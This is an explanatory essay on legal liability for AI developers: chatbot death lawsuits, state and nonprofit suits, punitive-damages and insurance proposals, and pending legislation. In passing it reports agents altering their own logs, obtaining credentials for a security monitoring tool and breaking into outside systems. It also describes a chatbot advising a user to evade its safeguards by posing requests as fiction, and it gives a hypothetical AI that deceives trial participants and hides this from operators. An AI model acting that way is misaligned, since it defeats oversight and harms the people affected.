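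This would work only if keeping records were compulsory. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of their systems and details of the tools their agents use, and give them to investigators on request. Even complete logs may be unreliable, because some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter theirs. During the July 19 intrusion, agents also gained access to credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. METR argued in October that developers should treat monitoring tools as critical to security. At a minimum, they could keep a second copy of the records where agents cannot reach it.

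## Lawsuits over harm from chatbots and AI agents

Dozens of lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots are the first real test of how liability affects AI companies. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so no victim's family could sue.

### Two deaths

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and characters that users invent. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes romantically or sexually, and wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and suspected social media was the cause. In February 2024 he died by suicide, shortly after a last exchange with the character. This account comes from the 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*,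 in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to accept his mother's allegations as true at that stage of the case.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She claimed negligence, defective design and failure to warn. In a design claim, the plaintiff argues that a safer version of the product was possible. Garcia pointed to the lack of age checks and to characters that insisted they were real people. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company did not tell customers about a danger it knew or should have known about.

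Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and coached him (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, saying that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

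### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Character Technologies and Google asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit. They argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected its output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead.

The first argument matters because strict liability for defects applies to products, and courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway held the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

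A missing age check falls clearly on the product side of that line. Flattery is harder to classify, because a chatbot flatters people with words. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. His objection applies most strongly to the later suits over ChatGPT, in which plaintiffs complain of its flattery and humanlike manner as well as features such as its memory of past conversations.

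The companies based their free-speech argument on their users' right to receive information, but Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Her wording left them free to raise the argument again once there was evidence. Goldman thinks she was plainly wrong, because strings of words are speech whoever produces them. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory.

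Conway also allowed claims against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that engineers first built the underlying model at Google. Goldman warns that under this reasoning, any developer could be strictly liable for what other companies build on its model.

No higher court reviewed these rulings. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia, and the court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. Conway's decision does not bind other judges, but it showed plaintiffs' lawyers that such a suit could survive a motion to dismiss.

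On February 3, 2026, a California judge grouped the Raine case with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a single judge could take over (Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The group later grew to 19 suits, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Grouping spares each family from gathering the same evidence about the same model, but a family that was ready to proceed has to wait for the rest.

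### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their products around the time of these suits.

| Date | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Character.AI stopped rating its app as suitable for 12-year-olds | Six months after Sewell Setzer's death; no suit yet |
| October 22, 2024 | Character.AI announced stricter content limits for minors and a notice after an hour's use | Garcia filed her suit the same day |
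| December 12, 2024 | Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and planned parental controls | Texas families had sued three days earlier |
| April 29, 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users | Users had complained publicly |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI added reminders to take breaks | Three weeks before the Raine suit |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI published plans for handling distress and admitted that safeguards can weaken in long chats | The Raines filed their suit the same day |
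| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launched parental controls | Federal regulators had opened an inquiry and the Senate had held a hearing that month |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announced an end to open-ended chats for under-18s, with age checks | More families had sued in September; California had just passed a chatbot law |
| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI began estimating users' ages to protect minors | Seven more suits had arrived in November |

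The dates suggest that outside pressure sped up some of these changes. OpenAI promised parental controls one week after the Raines sued and delivered them within a month. But companies cannot build such features in a day, so the same-day announcements must have drawn on earlier work. That work could still have been a response to the suit, because a company may learn of a suit before it is public, when a lawyer writes or a reporter asks for comment.

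The effect of the lawsuits is hard to separate from that of news coverage and government inquiries, because all three arrived together. Garcia and Matthew Raine spoke at the Senate hearing in September 2025, where Garcia (2025) described chatbots whose memory builds a psychiatric profile of a child. Her suit drew public attention to her story, and that publicity may have influenced the company more than the damages she might have won.

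If a suit against one company makes others more careful, comparing companies that have been sued over chatbot deaths with those that haven't will understate the effect of liability. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, though nobody had sued it over a chatbot death. This suggests that a company need not be a defendant to act, but Meta was facing the same federal inquiry as its competitors and could see what was happening to them. The law firm McGuireWoods has told companies that the litigation warrants attention to product design, warnings and age checks.

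These dates don't show that the changes prevented harm. OpenAI said that an update in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, but the company did the measuring itself, and it measured the model's answers rather than harm to users. Nobody has published a study of chatbot injuries like the one that compared small airplanes before and after 1994.

In a few cases, courts have told AI companies directly what to do. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing and to give her lawyers his chat logs. The order prevented OpenAI from choosing to restore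 the account before that hearing.

### What a family has to prove

Suppose a woman with epilepsy asks a chatbot how to stop taking her medication. It writes a schedule for reducing the dose, she follows it, and she dies during a seizure. Parents made a similar allegation against OpenAI in October 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The figures that follow are invented.

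Her family must first show that the developer owed her a duty of care. That is fairly easy, because she was a user and the danger was foreseeable. Conway found a duty in Garcia's case because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control.

Duty is harder to establish when a user hurts someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). American law generally does not require people to control strangers, but there are exceptions. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens, but no such rule yet exists for chatbots.

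The victims of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people there in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police to the first account, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). However, a company can ban an account without knowing that its user will attack a school, and if companies had to report every alarming conversation, the police would receive many harmless people's private messages.

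The family of the woman with epilepsy must next show what reasonable care required. Suppose a million people a year ask the chatbot about stopping such drugs, and the developer could make it refuse to write schedules for doing so and refer people to a doctor instead. Building this safeguard would cost $2 million, and the lost help would be worth $20 a person, for a total burden of $22 million. If refusing would prevent five deaths a year, valued at $10 million each, the benefit would be $50 million. Because this exceeds the burden, a developer that omits the safeguard would be negligent under Learned Hand's test.

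But some people who cannot get a schedule will stop their medication abruptly, which can be more dangerous. If four of them die as a result, refusing saves a net of only one life. The benefit falls to $10 million, and leaving the safeguard out is reasonable. The developer has the usage data needed to tell which case applies, but the family does not.

A claim for defective design can ease this problem. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker, which has the data, must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Much therefore depends on whether a chatbot counts as a product.

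A family must also prove causation, which in a civil court means showing a chance of more than one in two that the chatbot's schedule caused the death. Suppose 2 in 10,000 people who reduce the drug without medical advice die, compared with 3 in 10,000 who follow the schedule. Two of every three deaths among the chatbot's users would then have happened anyway, so the chance that the schedule caused any particular death is one in three. On these statistics alone, every family loses, and the developer pays nothing for the third of the deaths that it caused. If the rate with the schedule were 5 in 10,000, the chance would be three in five and every family would win, including the two-fifths whose relatives would have died anyway.

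Evidence about the individual can show whether a chatbot caused the harm, even when averages cannot. If the transcript shows that the woman meant to keep taking her medication until the chatbot suggested stopping, her family's case is much stronger. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts do not by themselves defeat the claim in his case, because the law also protects vulnerable people. The question is whether he would still have died without the conversations.

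Counting deaths among chatbot users does little to show whether chatbots caused them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would have died even if they had never used a chatbot, and chatbots may have helped others stay alive.

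Finally, suppose the woman falsely told the chatbot that her doctor had approved the plan. In California, misuse the maker could have foreseen usually reduces an award but does not defeat the claim. If the jury put the loss at $5 million and gave her 60 percent of the blame, the developer would pay $2 million. A jury similarly divided the blame for a crash on Autopilot, holding Tesla one-third responsible.

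Developers know that people invent stories to get around restrictions, so they will struggle to argue that such workarounds were unforeseeable. In the Tumbler Ridge case, CP24 cites a report in *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT told the shooter she could get around its safeguards by presenting scenarios as fiction. OpenAI has also argued that Adam Raine broke its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, but such a rule is weak evidence that a company took care if the company made little effort to enforce it.

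### What lawsuits bring to light

A plaintiff whose suit survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath. In this process, called discovery, a judge can order a company to hand over records it does not want to share. Outside researchers rarely get such access. METR's investigators, for example, saw what OpenAI agreed to show them after the Hugging Face attack.

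In October 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to give authors and news publishers internal emails and Slack messages about its training data, including messages about the deletion of a library of pirated books. She rejected most of OpenAI's confidentiality claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). In a safety case, a judge could similarly order a company to hand over messages about which tests staff skipped before a release.

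So far, the public has learned more about what chatbots told users than about how companies made their decisions. In the Raine case, OpenAI (2025) submitted the transcripts under seal, and the family chose to keep only part of them secret. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI asked the court to seal the shooter's conversations. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026, and ordered their release on December 8, except for passages such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited a federal law on the privacy of electronic communications, but Corley found it had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. *Mother Jones* had already published much of the material.

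Some of the most useful evidence in the Raine case was available without discovery because OpenAI had published it. In October 2025, Adam Raine's family amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules on conversations about suicide before he died. An earlier, stricter rule helps a plaintiff show that a safer design was possible, so a company that publishes its rules takes a legal risk that competitors avoid by keeping theirs secret.

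Settlement can keep the rest of the evidence from the public. Judges presume that the public may see documents filed with important motions, but not the much larger number that the two sides exchange. Companies usually hand these over under a confidentiality order, and the other side often has to return or destroy them when the case ends. If the case settles before trial, nobody outside the case might ever read them. By contrast, the NTSB publishes its findings on an air crash whether or not the airline settles. But a family has good reasons to settle, including money, privacy and avoiding the strain of a trial.

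Some states limit this secrecy. Florida law, for example, makes an agreement unenforceable to the extent that it conceals a public hazard. A broader remedy would be to require companies to give a regulator any safety evidence they produce in a lawsuit, even if the settlement terms stay private.

### Suits by the states

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits, coordinated by the same lawyers. Their main claim is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints cite encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, the collection of children's data and the Hugging Face attack. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous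 agents.

A state that sues OpenAI for misleading the public usually has to prove only that the company made statements likely to deceive consumers, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Such suits are therefore easier to win than the families' suits, but they tie the penalty to what a company said instead of how dangerous its product was.

Besides money, the eight states have asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September, Florida asked its court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida's motion was still pending in November, so no judge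 had ordered the pause. The pause also came while OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face attack, and it may have begun before Florida filed.

### Suing before a disaster

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Unlike the families, they are asking for a court order and no damages. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, by Platkin LLP, quotes the companies' leaders, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also lists cases in which AI agents entered outside computer systems.

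California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful and unfair business practices and lets courts order a company to stop them. The nonprofits argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of a whole community. Courts can act against a nuisance before it hurts anyone, as with explosives stored in a town. The complaint also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Damages awarded after such an incident would not compensate victims if nobody could pay.

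Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers skeptical of suing before a disaster, and California law presents several obstacles. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits may meet this test, because the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a medical association could sue over staff time it diverted to fighting an insurer's policy. California's attorney general, who made similar claims against OpenAI four days later, does not have to show a loss.

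The nonprofits must also persuade a judge that the threatened harm is likely enough to justify an order now. Amodei's 25 percent is a personal estimate about the future of AI in general, not a prediction about any one company's next model, and the companies can call experts who put the risk far lower. Some nuisance claims against technology companies have also failed. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

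The greatest obstacle may be the size of the remedy, a halt to frontier AI. California judges can decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy, as this one would. An order would also bind only the five defendants, so developers elsewhere could continue.

The nonprofits have a stronger case over the agents' break-ins, because these have already happened. A judge who would not halt development might still forbid the companies to test hacking agents on systems connected to the internet. That order would be narrow, like California's ban on Waymo's cars driving on freeways.

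## Proposals to make AI developers pay for risks of disaster

The nonprofits that sued five AI developers in November 2026 want a court to act before a disaster because damages might be worthless afterwards. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so an accident that killed a million people would cause about $10 trillion in harm. Even a developer worth $500 billion could pay only a twentieth of that, which would make it judgment-proof, and after a worse disaster there might be no working court to hear the case.

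### Charging for the disaster in advance

Weil proposes to make AI developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When an AI accident does harm that the developer can afford to pay for, but the way it happened suggests that the harm could easily have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers for a risky drug. It deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would also receive $20 million in punitive damages.

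The award has to be larger if the smaller accident was itself unlikely, because the developer pays only when that accident happens. Let *p* be the chance of an accident that leads to a successful suit, *q* the chance of the disaster and *H* the harm it would do. If nobody could collect anything after the disaster, the punitive award *D* should satisfy

*pD* = *qH*, so *D* = *qH*/*p*.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance (*p*) of causing an accident that leads to a successful suit, and a one-in-a-million chance (*q*) of causing a disaster too large to compensate, with $10 trillion in harm (*H*). The expected uncompensated harm is *q* × *H*, or $10 million. To make the developer bear that amount, courts would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages (*qH*/*p*) in each successful suit. The developer would then pay up to $10 million for a safeguard that prevented both kinds of accident.

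| Estimated chance of the disaster | Expected uncompensated harm | Punitive damages in each suit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $10 billion |

Weil would also make developers strictly liable, because plaintiffs would struggle to prove negligence when nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told Filan that judges could class the training and use of some AI systems as "abnormally dangerous", as they do blasting, but probably won't without legislation.

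Finally, he would require developers to buy liability insurance in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous abilities. A chief executive who dismissed the danger would still have to convince an insurer to cover the model before releasing it.

### Who estimates the one in a million?

Under Weil's plan, a jury would estimate the probability after hearing experts from both sides. He accepts that this is difficult but argues that regulators face the same problem, since they can't tell how strict to be without some estimate of the risk. A jury would at least know how the system had failed. He adds that juries don't have to be accurate in every case, as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the payment they expect on average.

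That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because errors by the same factor in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose the right award is $1 billion, but half of juries estimate the probability at a tenth of its true value and half at ten times. The awards would be $100 million and $10 billion, an average of $5.05 billion, or about five times the right amount.

Regulators often need less precision than Weil suggests. A safeguard that costs $500,000 and prevents the disaster is worth requiring at every probability in the table, even though the highest punitive award is a hundred times the lowest. His argument is stronger when the safeguard is expensive, or when regulators don't know which safeguard to require.

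### If small accidents don't come first

The plan works only if developers expect an accident whose damages they could pay to come before one too large for them to pay for. It would do little about a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage. Weil concedes this and says other policies would be needed if smaller accidents are unlikely to come first. He adds that the smaller accidents don't have to happen for the plan to work, because a developer that expects to be sued over them will try to prevent them.

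The Hugging Face attack was the kind of accident he has in mind. Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, and the prospect of a billion-dollar award would have given it a strong reason to do so. But OpenAI might have been less willing to disclose the attack if it risked having to pay $1 billion. Punitive damages for near-disasters would therefore need to come with compulsory reporting and heavier penalties for concealment.

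Developers might also prevent only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. Suppose a $2 million filter would stop the small accident but leave the disaster just as likely, while an $8 million redesign would prevent both. Either would save the developer its $10 million in expected punitive damages, so the developer would buy the filter.

Weil would address this by making the punitive award depend on how much the measures that prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. An accident that a simple filter could have stopped would then carry little or no punitive award. This removes the extra incentive to buy the filter, but the developer's reason to pay for the redesign would still have to come from something else, such as regulation.

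### What the Constitution allows

Courts would have to change two rules for the plan to work. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which few plaintiffs could prove against a developer that had tried to be careful. The Supreme Court also prefers punitive awards below ten times compensatory damages, while the award in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times compensatory damages. At a ratio of nine to one, a $1 billion punitive award would require about $111 million in compensatory damages.

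The Court has sometimes allowed more when the potential harm was much greater than the actual harm. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, though it may consider the risk to them when deciding how badly the company behaved. Nearly all of the award Weil proposes would be for harm to people outside the case that had not happened.

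Weil expects little help from judges, because courts did not adopt a similar proposal that Polinsky and Shavell made decades ago to base punitive damages on deterrence. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it could not override the Constitution. Weil thinks a statute might still help with the constitutional problem, because it would give developers fair warning of what they might owe.

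### What insurers will cover

Weil said in 2024 that, as he understood it, the largest insurance policies covered about $10 billion. That is roughly the value regulators put on 1,000 lives, and a thousandth of the harm in the example above. He would therefore use insurance and ordinary damages for harm up to the amount a developer could insure, and punitive damages for the risk of anything worse.

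Developers appear to have far less coverage than that. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Specialist insurers do sell policies for ordinary failures, such as a customer-service chatbot giving wrong answers.

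Compulsory insurance would make insurers check a developer's precautions, but mainly those against losses the policy covers. An insurer that owes at most $10 billion has no more reason than the developer to treat a $10 trillion accident as worse than a $20 billion one. Insurers also lack a long record of AI accidents on which to base prices.

Compulsory insurance is no substitute for liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) points out that premiums will not reflect a developer's risks if gaps in the law excuse the developer from paying for the harm.

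Another option is to copy the nuclear industry's pooled insurance and liability cap. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering a cap to developers that earn federal certification for their safety practices. Weil objects that a liability cap makes sense for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe, but that the worst risks from AI are the ones developers most need to bear.

A pool of AI developers would weaken each member's incentive to prevent accidents less than the nuclear pool does, because it would have fewer members. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would pay a fifth of the damages from its own accident, compared with about 1 percent for a company with a single reactor. The developers would also have a reason to inspect one another, but competitors who share that much information may need protection from antitrust law. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee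 tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that AI companies have lobbied for an exemption, which Senator Josh Hawley flatly opposes.

### Protection for developers that pass an audit

A safe harbor protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a set standard. Under the AI AGENT Act, a 2026 Senate bill, a company certified by a recognized outside body would be presumed to comply with the bill's rules unless someone proved otherwise, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would have limited developers' civil liability when professionals such as doctors used their tools. The limit would not have covered reckless or willful misconduct, NBC News reported.

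Supporters argue that developers will take audits seriously if passing one protects them from liability. Predictable rules can also stop a careful company from holding back a useful product for fear of an unpredictable jury. But full protection removes liability as a reason to do anything the auditor doesn't require. If a developer passes its audit and then finds a $1 million repair that would prevent $5 million of expected harm, the repair would save it money only if it were still liable for that harm.

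The quality of the audit therefore matters a great deal, as it did in the chemical industry. A presumption that plaintiffs can rebut is safer than immunity, as long as they can get the internal records they need.

### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

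The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the claim is likely to be right. These rules would help a family that suspects a chatbot contributed to a death but cannot see how the developer tested the chatbot.

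They would do less about disasters. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and personal data, but not harm to a business's data, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover losses from its stolen code. It does not provide for punitive damages. A company can also usually defend itself by showing that the defect was undiscoverable with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could excuse some of the failures that worry AI researchers most.

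The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and prove that a company's fault caused the harm. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### The push in Congress

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. On September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House, and President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

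Existing law may not provide the liability Bessent wants. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. If an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own, perhaps no person intended the crime. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) adds that few precedents show how careful developers must be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and the business using its model.

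Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September to fill part of this gap. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable steps to prevent this. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

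OpenAI would have had trouble claiming ignorance under this rule, because it was testing its agents' ability to hack. At Boeing, individuals were protected because knowledge of the 737 MAX's software was scattered among many people, and a "should have known" standard reduces that protection. Murphy said executives could go to prison. The threat of prison might make executives ask more questions, but it would also give engineers more reason not to put their doubts in writing.

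| Proposal | What makes the developer liable | Must the victim prove carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate, September 2025) | A defective AI product causes harm | For some claims |
| Future of Life Institute model bill (July 2026) | A frontier model causes a catastrophe | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate, September 2026) | An agent hacks a computer | Yes |
| CLAIM Act (House draft, October 2026) | An agent harms someone | No |

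The AI LEAD Act would allow four kinds of claim, including negligent design and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect, according to Drug & Device Law (2025). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further by making it easier for third parties to sue when an AI system they did not choose to use harms them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The model bill deals most directly with disasters. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Its strict liability would start at roughly the level of harm that many companies could no longer pay for. It would give a developer worth $500 billion more incentive to prevent a $5 billion accident, but no added incentive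 to prevent losses beyond the developer's assets. Unlike Weil's plan, the bill does not charge developers for near-disasters.

Senate negotiators have also discussed combining a duty of care with direct government control. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If it also overrode state liability law, it could remove more deterrence than it added. A June 2026 House draft avoided this by expressly preserving product liability and other common-law claims (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026).

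### Useful work, small companies and open models

Critics argue that liability would slow useful work. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) says Hawley's earlier bills would set back American AI and the economy. Republicans at his September hearing worried about falling behind China.

Weil replies that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That is true only if the developer receives all the benefits. Suppose a model would earn its developer $300 million, give users $2 billion of value they don't pay for, and cause $1 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $1.3 billion, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $700 million and cancel the release. Weil would subsidize such projects, but officials would then have to estimate a model's benefits, and he doubts their ability to judge its risks.

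Liability could also entrench large companies. A startup with $200 million can't self-insure against a $10 billion loss, while a giant company might be able to. But the startup has less to lose, so without an insurance requirement it would have less reason to be careful. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts most small companies by covering only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and capable of causing a catastrophe. It also voids contracts that make customers pay for a frontier developer's liability.

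Open-weight models are harder to deal with because anyone can download and change them, and their developers cannot recall them. The same bill would hold a developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving such a model, including modified versions, for five years after release. Victims might still be unable to collect from a developer abroad, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's court judgments, but admits that it may not be feasible.

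Even a developer within a court's reach would not pay for every consequence. Weil gives the example of an open model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, leading OpenAI to rush out something dangerous. No court would hold the open model's developer responsible, so he thinks open releases may need direct regulation.

### Deciding before release

The government can also act before anyone is hurt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposes requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

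This could prevent a disaster that comes without warning, which Weil's plan cannot do. But the government would have to recognize the danger in advance, and the companies that understand these systems best would influence the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who favors relying on existing liability law, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

Weil would prefer that a regulator set the amount of insurance each model needs instead of approving or rejecting the model. A developer with good evidence of safety could then get a cheaper policy. This works for harms that insurers can cover, but no policy would exist for a possible $10 trillion disaster, so by requiring one the regulator would in effect be refusing permission.

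The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The government could order a shutdown or restrictions, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. This would help with a model running on the developer's own computers, but not with copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

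Even without a licensing law, the US government has intervened in AI model releases. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice.

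These interventions had an immediate effect that no lawsuit has yet matched, but they were less transparent than California's freeway ban on Waymo. In early November, the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its testing arrangement, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to pass.
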